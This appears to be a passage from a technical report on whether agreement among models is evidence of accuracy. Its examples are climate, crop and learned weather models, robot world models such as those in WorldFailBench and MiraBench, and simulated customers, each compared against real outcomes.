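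Annan and Hargreaves suggest a more modest way to think of an ensemble, as a set of independent samples from a distribution that represents what scientists collectively understand about the climate. They call even this optimistic. Suppose that it holds, and that reality behaves like one more sample from the same distribution. If $m_i$ and $m_j$ are two models' values and $o$ is the real one, each model's error is its distance from the same $o$, so the errors are correlated even if the models have nothing to do with each other:

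$$\operatorname{corr}(m_i - o,\; m_j - o) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(o)}{\operatorname{Var}(m) + \operatorname{Var}(o)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Abramowitz and colleagues report that two research groups have proposed this value of 0.5 for independent models. With this value and 24 models, the eigenvalue formula gives an effective number of 3.6, in the middle of Pennell and Reichler's range of three to four. Unrelated models would produce a figure this low if reality differed from each of them about as much as they differ from one another, so the low figure doesn't prove that modellers copied one another's mistakes.

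| Assumption | What the CMIP3 models would imply about climate sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 19 independent errors around the truth | 95% chance of 2.9 to 3.5 °C |
| 8 independent errors around the truth | 99% chance of 2.1 to 4.4 °C |
| 3 or 4 independent errors around the truth | 75% or 88% chance of 2.1 to 4.4 °C |
| Reality is one more sample like the 19 models | 90% chance of 2.1 to 4.4 °C |

The assumption in the last row, that reality will look like one more model, seems the most reasonable of the four, and a range of models is still useful under it. But the maps that fit it so well describe the climate of 1979 to 1999, which modellers had observed and, to some extent, tuned their models to match. The assumption is much less safe for conditions that nobody has observed. Even if it holds, averaging any number of models would leave half of the error variance.

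### When agreement still counts

Agreement among climate models can still be evidence. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd defended this view in 2015 without claiming that the models are independent. She considered models that share one causal factor, such as the warming effect of greenhouse gases, and differ in much else, such as their treatment of clouds. If all of them reproduce the warming of the 20th century, and separate evidence supports the parts in which they differ, their success probably doesn't depend on any particular cloud scheme. Lloyd concludes that their success supports the factor they share, so on her account having that factor in common doesn't undermine the evidence.

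Lloyd's argument works only if the models match some observations as well as each other. Tuning weakens it, since a model adjusted to match the 20th-century climate would match it even if some of its parts were wrong. The argument is most useful to the developer for the laws of motion. If several engines with different contact models all reproduce recorded falls and collisions, she has good reason to trust the mechanics they share.

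Another philosopher, Wendy Parker, was more doubtful in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011). She asked when agreement among models makes a prediction likely to be true, or should at least make scientists more confident of it. One argument is that at least one model in the ensemble is probably accurate enough for the question, and if so, a unanimous answer must be correct. Another is that the models would be much less likely to agree on the prediction if it were false. Parker concluded that scientists could not yet show that such conditions hold for interesting predictions about the future climate. She did not argue that the predictions are false, and other evidence, such as basic physics, can support them whether or not the models agree.

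The second argument is weak for the developer's five passes, because an unsafe policy had a 40% chance of passing in all five simulators.

Lloyd and Parker disagree less than they seem to. Lloyd relies on separate evidence for the models' parts and on how well the models match observations, while Parker asks what agreement on an untested prediction can add. Both give weight to agreement between models that differ in ways relevant to the question, so the same set of models can deserve trust on one question and not on another. For example, two simulators may have different graphics but take a bottle's friction from the same three recordings. If both show that a policy can find the bottle on a patterned tablecloth, that is better evidence than one simulator alone would give. But the second simulator adds almost nothing when both show that a fallen bottle stays where it is when the gripper touches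 it.

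## Does disagreement between models reveal what their data omit? Evidence from crop science

If the developer's five simulators disagreed about fallen bottles, she would know that at least one of them was wrong. It doesn't follow that close agreement is a sign that their data cover the case. Crop modellers can check whether it is, because they often run many models on the same fields and then compare the results with real harvests.

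### From weather to yield

A crop model simulates a field one day at a time. It uses the day's temperatures, rain and sunshine, along with the soil, planting date, fertiliser and irrigation, to track the water, carbon and nitrogen in the soil and plants. Temperature largely determines how fast the plants develop. Many models add up degree days, the number of degrees by which each day's average temperature exceeds a threshold, and simulated wheat flowers when the total reaches a value set for its variety.

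Meanwhile the leaves catch sunlight and turn it into plant matter. In one of the simpler designs, the grain yield is

$$Y = h \sum_t \varepsilon\, s_t\, R_t \left(1 - e^{-kL_t}\right)$$

Here $R_t$ is the sunlight on day $t$, $L_t$ is the leaf area above each square metre of ground, and $k$ measures how strongly leaves dim the light, so the bracket is the share of the light that the leaves catch. The plants produce $\varepsilon$ of plant matter per unit of light, and $s_t$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces that amount when they lack water or nitrogen. The harvest index, $h$, is the share of the plant that ends up as grain. Other models replace $\varepsilon$ with detailed equations for photosynthesis.

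Modellers take some of these numbers from field and laboratory trials and fit others to the observations they have. For growth stages, they usually fit the degree days that a variety needs to reach each one. Yield records alone can't determine all of these numbers. If a model's leaves catch 20% too little light and its harvest index is 25% too high, it still predicts the right yield, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

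Martre, Wallach and colleagues (2014), in *Multimodel ensembles of wheat growth*, found such offsetting errors when they compared 27 wheat models. In the model with the most accurate yields, the simulated leaves caught 83%, 74% and 51% of the light around flowering at sites in Argentina, India and the Netherlands, while the measured leaf area implies about 93% at all three. The model's yields were still accurate because its harvest indices were 19% to 93% too high. At the Dutch site its harvest index was 69%, above the theoretical maximum for wheat of about 62–64%. Nobody knows whether such errors would still cancel in very different weather.

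### The same data, different answers

In *Why is there so much variability in crop multi-model studies?*, Wallach, Palosuo and colleagues (2025) asked why modelling groups disagree even when they all receive the same data. They reanalysed three studies open to any modelling group. Thirty groups took part, using 23 different models. Two of the studies covered French varieties of winter wheat and the third an Australian spring wheat. Each group received weather, soil and farming details, plus the dates on which the wheat reached certain growth stages in some of the fields. The group then predicted these dates for the same fields and for others.

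Two to four groups ran the same model in three cases. Since these groups shared their equations, differences between their predictions had to come from their parameter values. Wallach and colleagues wrote each prediction as

$$y_{sp} = \mu + \alpha_s + \beta_{sp}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_s$ is the effect of using model structure $s$, and $\beta_{sp}$ is the effect of one group's parameters within that structure. The variance of the predictions is then the variance of $\alpha$ plus the variance of $\beta$. Groups with the same model reveal the variance of $\beta$, and comparisons across models supply the rest.

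For growth stages on which the groups had data, parameters accounted for an average of 69% of the variance and model structure for 31%. A second estimate, from groups that calibrated their models in two different ways, also gave 69%, but it is only partly independent because it reuses the first estimate of the structural variance. The result also depends on three repeated models and concerns growth stages, not yields.

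The groups' parameters differed because the groups fitted different parameters, kept different default values for the rest, and defined a good fit differently. Some chose what to fit by formal analysis, others by expert judgement and trial and error. When groups adopted a common calibration procedure, the variability among them fell by 22%.

The data themselves contributed nothing to this disagreement, since every group had the same ones. Let $D$ be the dataset that all groups receive and $y$ a group's prediction. Across all the datasets that they might have received,

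$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid D)\right] + \operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[y \mid D]\right)$$

The first term is the typical disagreement between groups that share a dataset, and comparing such groups can reveal only this term. The second is how far their average prediction would move if they all received a different dataset. If an unusual frost had delayed the wheat in most of the recorded fields, all the groups would tend to predict late dates elsewhere, but they would disagree with one another no more than before.

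A gap in the data can still widen disagreement, because modellers may fill it in different ways. The wheat studies allow a rough check of this. None of the datasets recorded emergence, when the shoots break through the soil, so the groups had to predict it from default values. In Australia they disagreed about emergence more than any other stage. The variances that Wallach and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 18 days, compared with 10 to 12 for the later stages. In France they disagreed about emergence least, by about 4 days compared with 6 to 9, partly because emergence comes soon after sowing and differences have little time to build up. Still, looking for missing data where the groups disagreed most would have revealed the gap in Australia but missed the same gap in France.

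### Why the average does well

The average of models that disagree is often surprisingly accurate. In the study by Martre and colleagues, the groups knew when the wheat had flowered and ripened at four sites, but saw the measurements of growth and yield only after finishing their simulations. Individual models did poorly, with a typical yield error of 1.25 tonnes per hectare when real yields ranged from 2.5 to 7.45. The median of all 27 models had a smaller error than any single model, though it ranked fourth by relative error. Across ten quantities, including leaf area and soil water, both the median and the mean ranked better overall than any single model. In 2018 Wallach and others also found, using five wheat studies with 25 models, that the mean or median often beat most of the models.

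Part of this success is guaranteed by arithmetic. For $N$ predictions $x_i$ with average $\bar{x}$, and a true value $T$,

$$(\bar{x} - T)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i - T)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

The squared error of the models' mean prediction equals their average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. The mean prediction's squared error therefore cannot exceed the models' average, even if every model is wrong in the same direction. Suppose three models predict crop losses of 5%, 10% and 15%, and the real loss is 30%. The models' squared errors average 417, and the squared error of their mean prediction is 400, but that prediction is still 20 percentage points too low.

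The average can be closer to the true value than every model in a single case only if some models overestimate it and others underestimate it. In the example, the third model was closer than the average. Over many cases, the average can still be more accurate than any one model if the model that comes closest at one site is far off at the next. That seems to have happened with the wheat.

Martre and colleagues also worked out how the error should fall as an ensemble grows. If $M$ models are a random sample of all possible models, the expected squared error of their mean over $K$ measurements is

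$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[(y_i - \mu_i)^2 + \frac{v_i}{M}\right]$$

where $y_i$ is the measured value, $\mu_i$ is the average prediction of all possible models, and $v_i$ is the variance between them. The first term corresponds to the common error $c$ of the earlier sections, which no number of models removes. In the wheat ensemble, ten models had already brought the error close to its lower limit.

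Martre and colleagues attribute the ensemble's success partly to the fact that each wheat model came out of work on a different, limited set of field data, so an average over models is in a sense also an average over datasets. This matters to the developer because five simulators trained on the same robot recordings don't have this advantage. Martre and colleagues also leave open whether ensembles would do as well under conditions they did not test, such as a changed climate.

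### The summer of 2003

Extreme weather provides such conditions. In the summer of 2003, heat and drought cut the European Union's maize production by 21% and its wheat production by 11%. *State-of-the-art global models underestimate impacts from climate extremes* (Schewe et al., 2019) compared reported yields with those that 12 global crop models simulated from the period's weather. It measured each country's loss in standard deviations from its normal yield, after removing the long-term trend, so a model with the wrong average yield could still score well if it showed how unusual 2003 was.

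Five countries had a maize loss of more than one standard deviation, and in three of them all 12 models underestimated it. For wheat, all the models underestimated the loss in two of nine countries, and more than three-quarters of them did so in seven. The worst failures were in France and Italy, where every model underestimated the losses of both crops. The actual maize losses there were about three and four standard deviations, respectively. Nearly half the models simulated a better wheat harvest than usual in France, Italy, Portugal and Greece. The models often disagreed widely, but in France and Italy the actual losses were still outside their full range.

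All 12 models underestimated the losses in five of the 14 cases. If the models were independent and as likely to err upwards as downwards, all 12 would do so in about one case in 4,000. The comparison is slightly biased against the models because it includes only countries with large real losses. Other things, such as pests, tend to have gone wrong in those countries too, and a model driven by weather could not predict them. This probably explains some of the smaller underestimates, but it hardly explains why all 12 models missed the losses at the centre of a record heat wave.

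The models did better in eastern Europe, for example in Hungary and Bulgaria. Models of extreme events also don't always err on the mild side, so a shared error can produce false alarms as well as false reassurance. Schewe and colleagues also tested models of river flow, which matched the low water in the Rhine and much of the Danube basin well. But at five of 12 measuring stations, at least three-quarters of the models showed a large shortfall where the real one was smaller.

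### Thirteen models in extreme weather

A single summer might have been a special case. In *Global gridded crop models underestimate yield losses from climatic extremes*, Auer, De Maeyer and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from the Inter-Sectoral Impact Model Intercomparison Project (ISIMIP) by comparing them with yield estimates for small areas from 1981 to 2016. The test covered maize, rice, soy and winter wheat around the world, and looked separately at four kinds of extreme weather. An error in the yield estimates would make all 13 models look less accurate.

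| Weather | Events in which models show any loss | Cases in which models underestimate the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dry or hot | about 70% | over half, for every model |
| Very wet | under 50% | 83–95%, from best to worst model |
| Hot and dry together | close to 100%, but fewer near the equator | 38–77%, from best to worst model |

The models simulated a below-normal yield in fewer than half of the wet-weather events. A model without weather data would do so about half the time by chance, so the simulated yields barely responded to these events. For heat or drought, the models usually simulated a loss but underestimated its size.

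The main exception was weather that was both hot and dry. Most models overestimated the damage it did to soy. For maize, the median of the models overestimated the damage in 52.1% of cases and underestimated it in 47.9%, close to the even split one would hope for. The models therefore don't underestimate the damage from every kind of extreme.

For maize in very wet conditions, the ensemble median underestimated the loss in 96.2% of cases, more often than any single model. The best model did so in 73.7%. Suppose, for example, that five models predict yield changes of −25%, −12%, −4%, 0% and +3%, and the real change is −20%. One model is close, but the median is −4%. If a different model comes closest each time, the median will keep missing the most accurate prediction. In slides from 2024 on the same project, Auer and de Maeyer (*ISIMIP3 round*) warned that the median of widely diverging models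 leaves decision makers with the impression of "no problem, nothing much to do".

Disagreement between the models was useful information in such cases, and taking the median discarded it. A developer who relies on a majority vote among her simulators takes the same risk. If one of the five shows the bottle rolling off the table and the other four do not, she should find out why before accepting the majority result.

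Heinicke and colleagues (2022), in *Global gridded crop models underestimate yield responses to droughts and heatwaves*, had earlier found much the same for heat and drought. But their 13 models also came from ISIMIP, and Heinicke and Schewe both co-wrote the newer study, so the three studies do not independently confirm the result.

In field experiments, researchers warm some plots of rice and leave others alone, so they know what caused any difference in yield. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Global crop models underestimate how rice responds to extreme heat* (2026) describes a comparison of 214 such observations with seven crop models. For 1 °C of global warming, the experiments implied a yield loss of 8.1% and the models a loss of 3.8%. Choosing cases by their outcome cannot explain that gap, because the researchers decided which plots to warm before they knew the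 yields. According to TABLE, a website on food research, days above 30 °C caused most of the loss, mainly by lowering the harvest index.

### Data, processes or inputs

Faulty weather data is one possible explanation, since every crop model needs daily weather and many regions have few weather stations. In *Strong regional influence of climatic forcing datasets on global crop model ensembles*, Ruane, Phillips and colleagues (2021) used up to 91 combinations of 14 crop models and 11 weather datasets. Most of the datasets start from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by repeatedly feeding observations into a forecasting model. The datasets' builders then adjust the results to match records from weather stations and satellites.

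Nine of the 11 datasets use records from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, and six take sunshine from one NASA product. One widely used dataset was very close to the median for sunshine, which Ruane and colleagues attribute to the shared NASA data. They caution that the median may not be the true value, because the observations and methods share biases.

For temperature and rain, however, disagreement pointed to missing observations. Ruane and colleagues divided the spread between datasets in a given year by how much their average typically varies from year to year. A value above 1 means the datasets differ from one another more than their average typically varies between years. Values were high in the western Amazon, central and western Africa and Borneo, where good observations are hard to get. With few records to adjust to, a dataset depends more on its own forecasting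 model, and these models differ. This is the best evidence in crop science that disagreement can reveal a gap in the data.

The reverse inference, from agreement to accuracy, fails in Europe. The weather datasets agree well there, but the crop models missed the 2003 losses in Western Europe, and Auer and colleagues found that they systematically underestimate that region's losses in every kind of extreme weather. Agreement between datasets about temperature doesn't show whether the models correctly simulate the effect of heat on maize.

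Poor weather data also explain little of what went wrong in 2003. When Schewe and colleagues switched to another weather dataset, the crop results stayed broadly the same, except for a better match in Italy. The choice of dataset can matter more elsewhere. Ruane and colleagues found that every dataset gave the closest match to reported harvests in at least one major producing country. They recommend using several crop models with several weather datasets, if one of the datasets is known to work well in the region, but note that bigger ensembles aren't always better.

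A different shared input did affect the 2003 results. All the crop models assumed that irrigated fields received as much water as they needed, however dry the rivers were. In France's Vienne basin, where farmers irrigate a lot of maize, the river was unusually low that summer. The models' results for French maize became more realistic with irrigation switched off. The experiment's irrigation assumption therefore caused part of the error, and it would have affected even models with entirely separate equations and calibration data.

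Schewe and colleagues suggest other causes for wheat. Models have trouble with vernalisation, the period of cold that winter wheat needs before it can flower. In many of them, the wheat may have ripened before a heat wave that damaged the real crop. The models also used fixed planting dates and a constant number of degree days to maturity.

Missing processes seem to be the most likely reason that crop models underestimate wet-weather losses, but the evidence is mixed. Waterlogged soil deprives roots of oxygen, and only five of the 13 models that Auer and colleagues tested simulate this. Those five also underestimated most wet-weather losses, so including the process is evidently not enough. Two models that came closer than the rest for rice, CROVER and pDSSAT, don't simulate waterlogging. *Gaps and strategies for accurate simulation of waterlogging impacts on crop productivity* (2025) reviewed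 21 crop models and found serious deficiencies in how they handle the rise of water through the soil, the crop's recovery afterwards and the effects on soil nitrogen. AgMIP adds that no single model captures all the relevant processes.

Auer and colleagues estimated how much particular model features help. For soy in very wet conditions, a model with none of the features they studied would underestimate the loss 91% of the time. Adding a simulation of carbon and nitrogen cycling in the soil would reduce that only to 81%.

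It is unclear how much of the error comes from missing data. Models calibrated on ordinary years may have the wrong parameters for extreme years, but their equations may also be unable to represent the damage with any parameters. To separate these causes, researchers could calibrate the same models with and without extreme years, then test both versions on other extreme years. If adding extreme years removed the error, missing data would be the cause. If the models still shared the error, their equations would be the more likely cause, and more data of the same kind would not help much.

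The irrigation result suggests a check that takes less work for the developer. The crop models all made that assumption, so comparing their results could not have exposed it, but switching it off showed how much depended on it. She could do something similar by listing the settings her simulators share, such as the friction between bottle and table, and changing each one in all of them at once. If lowering the friction turns five passes into five failures, the simulators' agreement depended on a number she can measure on the real table.

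## Do world models miss the same failures?

Scientists wrote most of the equations in climate and crop models, so they can at least read one another's assumptions. World models learned how objects behave from recordings, so nobody can look up the assumptions built into them about, for example, a fallen bottle. Testing whether several world models make the same errors requires running them on the same cases and comparing the results with a reference, as Zhang and colleagues did with seven models in WorldFailBench.

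### Seven world models and a rerun

Most of the tests use RoboTwin, a conventional physics simulator of a two-armed robot, as the reference. Five policies each made 50 attempts at each of 20 RoboTwin tasks, such as stacking bowls or hanging a mug on a rack. The policies then attempted the same tasks inside each world model, starting from the same images. Two AI models judged whether each generated video showed a success, and an expert settled their disagreements. Experts also recorded the stage of each failure and whether the policy had attempted the wrong step or carried out the right step badly.

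The policies behave partly at random, so even a perfect copy of RoboTwin would not reproduce the original results exactly. To see how well a perfect copy would score, the team ran every policy in RoboTwin a second time from the same starting scenes.

| Compared with the first RoboTwin runs | Rerun | Best world model | Worst world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.94 | 0.60 | −0.31 |
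| Correlation of failure rates at each stage | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
| Average error in the rate of each failure type, in points | 6.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |

PlayWorld, RoboWorld and others reported correlations near 0.9 or higher, but this test is harder. It compares five policies within each task, and three of them are versions of one policy trained on different amounts of data. Similar policies make a low correlation more likely, as the earlier formula shows. Still, the rerun's 0.94 means that the differences between the policies were repeatable, and the world models mostly failed to reproduce them. The best model, DW05, apparently had an advantage because its developers had already adapted it to RoboTwin. The second best, GE-Sim, reached only 0.26.

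Low correlations show that the models are wrong, but each could be wrong in a different way. In one task, the robot has to line up three blocks by size, and a policy called FastWAM usually fails to grasp the smallest one.

| Share of all runs | Fails to grasp the small block | Fails to place a block |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin | 66% | 16% |
| BWM | 66% | 10% |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 30% | 42% |
| Ctrl-World | 22% | 14% |
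| A2World | 20% | 44% |
| DW05 | 20% | 24% |
| DreamDojo | 6% | 46% |
| GE-Sim | 6% | 30% |

Six of the seven models showed far too few missed grasps, and five of those six showed too many failed placements. Anyone who went by the majority would have tried to improve the wrong skill. A likely explanation is the error Yin and colleagues found, in which a world model shows the gripper holding an object it actually missed, so the policy carries on and fails later. However, Zhang and colleagues chose this task as an illustration, so it may exaggerate how often the models make the same errors.

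### Where a policy stops working

The most relevant tests for the developer are those where a small change to the scene makes a policy fail. The team moved, turned or resized one object step by step in RoboTwin and ran the policy ten times at each step. They kept 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions between which the success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points, then repeated the runs with new random seeds to re-estimate each change. They also ran the policy ten times per condition in each world model.

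Testing seven world models on 60 pairs gives 420 comparisons, and in 400 of them the model understated the size of the change. The 20 exceptions can involve at most 20 pairs, so all seven models understated the change on at least 40 pairs. The errors were usually large, averaging between 46 and 72 points depending on the model and the kind of change.

This result is weaker evidence of a shared blind spot than it appears, because independent errors would produce much the same pattern. If seven models each understated 95% of the changes independently, all seven would do so on about 43 pairs. The team also kept only large changes, so even a model that produced random results would usually show a smaller change. The result therefore establishes that all seven models respond too weakly to changes in the scene, but not that they share a particular misconception. The distinction makes little practical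 difference to the developer, because errors this common coincide whether or not they have a common cause.

The bottle from the start of the report is one of the 60 pairs. In RoboTwin, the policy LingBot-VLA-v2 succeeded in every run with the bottle turned by 60 degrees and failed in every run at 80 degrees. Between the same two angles, success fell by 20 points each in A2World and GE-Sim, stayed the same in one other world model, and rose in the remaining four. With ten runs at each angle, a fall of 20 points is a difference of two runs, which could easily be chance. Averaging the seven models would have hidden even those falls. The smallest possible rise with ten runs is 10 points, so the four rises total at least 40 points and cancel the two falls.

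The models did disagree about the bottle, and across all the pairs they had different weaknesses. Ctrl-World got the direction of the change right for 76% of size changes but only 36% of rotations, while GE-Sim got it right for 42% of size changes and 59% of rotations. The rerun scored between 95% and 100%. A developer who used both models would have a somewhat better chance of noticing a problem than one who used either alone. These percentages are rough, though, because there were about 20 pairs of each kind.

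All the boundary tests took place in simulation, so they measure how well learned simulators reproduce a conventional one. Nobody checked whether turning a real bottle by 20 degrees makes the policy fail. But RoboTwin can restore exactly the same scene hundreds of times, which would be very hard with a real table.

Only two of the benchmark's tasks involve a real robot, the humanoid Unitree G1, which swept rubbish into a dustpan and put clothes in a basket. The team tested how well six of the world models reproduced 400 real runs by four versions of a policy for each task. Their average error in the rate of each failure type was between 9 and 24 percentage points, somewhat lower than in RoboTwin. But the team did not repeat the real runs, so it is unclear how much of that error even a perfect simulator would have had.

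### Shared recordings or a shared method?

The seven models had been trained differently before the experiment. Ctrl-World, for example, started from a version trained on DROID, while A2World and BWM started from their own developers' releases. DreamDojo, Cosmos-Predict2.5 and GE-Sim are related, but their correlations with RoboTwin's success rates differed, at −0.31, −0.08 and 0.26.

Despite these different histories, all seven models finished their training on the same expert recordings, and all use the same basic method, generating video from the robot's actions. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the recordings or the method causes an error that the models have in common.

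Results from LIBERO, the other conventional simulator in the benchmark, don't fit well with a popular explanation that the models learn to predict success because expert recordings contain few failures. In one LIBERO task, a policy puts a book in a desk caddy. Turning the book from 40 to 50 degrees cut the policy's success rate in the reference from 100% to 70%. DreamDojo, DW05 and GE-Sim all put it at 0% for both angles. All three underestimated the policy's success, although they too had trained on expert recordings. Perhaps small flaws in the generated images made the policy fail.

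Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested over-optimism more directly in *MiraBench*. They altered successful actions so that they should fail, for instance by weakening the grip or opening the gripper too early. They then checked whether videos generated by 12 world models showed the failure. Some models received the altered robot commands, and others received a written description of the mistake.

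| Models | Failures that the video showed as failures |
|---|---|
| Five models adapted to recordings of GR-1, a humanoid robot | 13–31% |
| DreamDojo without that adaptation | 49% (small version), 13% (large version) |
| Five general video generators | 36–87% |

Nine of the 12 models turned more than half of the failures into successes. The five models trained on GR-1 recordings had five of the six lowest scores on failures. Adapting the small DreamDojo to those recordings raised its completion rate on ordinary tasks from 14% to 92% but cut its score on failures from 49% to 23%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training only on successes.

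That is probably part of the cause, but the large DreamDojo scored 13% both before and after the adaptation. The earlier score would mean that the model turned 87% of failing actions into successes, which is hard to believe because it completed only 18% of ordinary tasks at that point. The score may partly reflect videos that hardly changed when the action did. The percentages also appear to be based on about 39 cases per model. If so, differences of 10 points mean little.

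### Weather models that learned from one record

A cleaner experiment would train the same model with and without certain recordings and compare the results. Weather researchers have done this. Learned weather models resemble world models because they predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then use that prediction to make the next one. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) lists the training data of ten such models. All ten learned mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and seven have no other source listed.

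In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a version of FourCastNet, one of the earlier AI weather models, without examples of strong tropical cyclones. They started with ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and removed every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower central pressure, so this removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. To check whether the smaller dataset was itself a problem, they trained a control version with a random quarter of the samples removed but all the strong storms kept.

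Each version was trained five times from different random starting values and tested on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest level. The control version and the version trained on all the data forecast the storms' growth fairly well, though both made the storms somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong tropical storms predicted the storms' paths about as well, but not their strength. Its predicted pressures fell to around 980 hectopascals and hardly any lower, whereas Category 5 in ERA5 begins at 970. If a forecast started when the storm was already stronger than any in the training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

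Forecasts of Hurricane Lee in 2023 show that a model's forecasts can agree with each other and still be wrong. The researchers made 255 forecasts of Lee with each version, running its five trained copies from 51 slightly different starting conditions. Almost all the forecasts from the complete version and the control reached Category 5. All 255 from the version trained without strong storms stayed well short of it. Someone who saw only those 255 would have been confident that Lee posed no extreme danger. The usual accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem, because all versions did about equally well on global weather and on weaker storms.

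Two other versions were trained without strong storms from just one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. Both still forecast Category 5 storms in that region much better than the version trained without any strong tropical storms. For three of 13 storms in the western Pacific, the version trained without that region's strong storms did about as well as the one trained on the full data. FourCastNet had evidently learned something about strong storms in one ocean that also applied in another.

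Storms outside the tropics did not help, although their pressure can fall just as low and the training data contained plenty of them. They develop by a different mechanism and have a different relationship between wind and pressure. By the same logic, recordings of fallen bottles in another kitchen may help the developer more than recordings of other objects on her own table.

Only the data changed, so missing data caused this failure. The method matters too, because a physics-based model does not need examples of strong storms to compute one. Sun and colleagues expect other learned weather models to have the same weakness, but they tested only one model and one kind of extreme.

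Newer models have predicted extremes better than that experiment might suggest. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared learned models that produce a range of possible forecasts with the European centre's physics-based system. The learned models predicted record-breaking heat better in every region. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports a similar advantage for most weather variables it examined, even in conditions beyond local historical records. Both results are consistent with the cyclone experiment, because a temperature that breaks the record in one place may be common in another, and FourCastNet could also learn from other regions.

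The choice of score also affects such comparisons. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that a physics-based model usually does better when researchers count only cases in which an extreme event occurred. Learned models generally do better when false alarms matter more than misses. A developer who worries about fallen bottles cares mostly about misses, so a simulator could do better on a score that penalizes false alarms more heavily and still be a poor choice for her.

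### An error in the shared record

ERA5 understates the peak winds of tropical cyclones, so every model that learns from it could acquire the same error. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) looked for this error in two Google DeepMind models, FGN and GenCast. Both predicted cyclone positions better than the European centre's physics-based system (FGN did so for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025), but both predicted winds that were too weak. Although their final training used more recent data with stronger winds, the strengths they predicted stayed closer to ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance does not prove that ERA5 caused the error. The two models also come from the same company, so they may share more than data.

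DeepMind's specialised cyclone model corrects the error with a second source of data. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) explain that reconstructions of global weather are too coarse to capture a storm's strongest winds, so they also trained the model on IBTrACS, a database of experts' records of the path, strength and size of nearly 5,000 storms. It takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with about 20 terabytes for the global weather data. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's average error in position after five days was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the European physics-based system. It also predicted storms' strength better than a specialised American hurricane model that works at much finer resolution.

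DeepMind's model has continued to do well in 2026. Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reviewed the season up to 6 September in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The model predicted storm tracks better than any other publicly available model, and its five-day forecasts beat the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center by up to 30%. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the official ones. In October, Hurricane Isaias struck the southeastern United States as a major storm. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP news agency report, the model had forecast a possible tropical cyclone a full week before Isaias formed.

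This success is consistent with the cyclone experiment, because DeepMind left the strong storms in its training data. It shows that learned models can forecast dangerous events very well when their training data include similar ones, and that a small amount of the right data can correct an error in a much larger shared source. The developer may not need to replace her simulators' training data if she can add good recordings of fallen bottles.

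### A new test every day

Forecasters know all this because they can repeatedly check their models against the weather. They issue each forecast before the weather happens, so nobody can have trained or tuned the model on the answer. The outcome follows within days and is the same for every model. Forecasters also can't choose which storms occur. Alet and colleagues imitated these conditions for past storms by fixing the model's design before testing it and, for each test year, training it only on data from earlier years. They have also published live forecasts since June 2025.

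Such tests exposed a serious error in the European centre's learned model. In the 2025 season, it predicted storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's model, but its forecasts of storm strength were less accurate than assuming typical values. In August 2026, its developers introduced a correction that cut the error on 2025 storms to a third. Comparing the model with others that learned from ERA5 might not have revealed the problem, because they could have had it too.

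Agreement between learned and physics-based weather models is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP that the learned models were trained on a baseline produced by physics-based models. An error in the physics-based model behind ERA5 can therefore reach the learned models through their training data. Observations of real storms are a better check on both.

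Most tests of robots and AI agents lack this steady supply of outcomes. When a world model predicts that a policy will clear a table, someone has to set up the same table and run the robot to check the prediction. Researchers usually do this once, for a paper, with tasks they chose. A company whose robots already work in restaurants could come closer to the forecasters' routine by saving the simulator's prediction for each table before the robot starts, then recording what happens.

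Even daily testing takes a long time to cover rare conditions. By the ERA5 standard that Sun and colleagues used, there were only 20 Category 5 storms in six years, and a storm stronger than any in the training data may not arrive for decades. Until then, a model that couldn't forecast such a storm may have as good a record as one that could.

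## Do simulated users and AI judges share errors?

A simulated customer is easier to check against reality than a simulated table, because researchers can give a person the same instructions as the language model and have both talk to the same agent. Two studies did this with τ-bench's customer-service tasks. AI judges are even easier to check, because many of the questions they grade have known answers.

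### Simulated customers and real people

Zhou and colleagues gave their 451 participants and 31 language models the same 165 tasks and the same agent, GPT-5.2, with three human conversations per task. To compare the models with people, they built an index from 0 to 100 that averages six scores. Four of these concern behaviour, such as how politely a customer writes or how often she expresses doubt. If a behaviour has the value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

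$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 47.6. Another part of the index compares how often the agent succeeded with simulated customers and with human ones, at five levels of task difficulty. The last part compares the ratings simulators and people gave the agent.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. When Zhou and colleagues compared three groups of people with one another in the same way, the people scored 92.7.

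| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of writing | 87.4 | 45.1 | 42.3 |
| Amount of information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 11.3 |
| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 13.5 |
| Reacting to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 5.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 23.1 |
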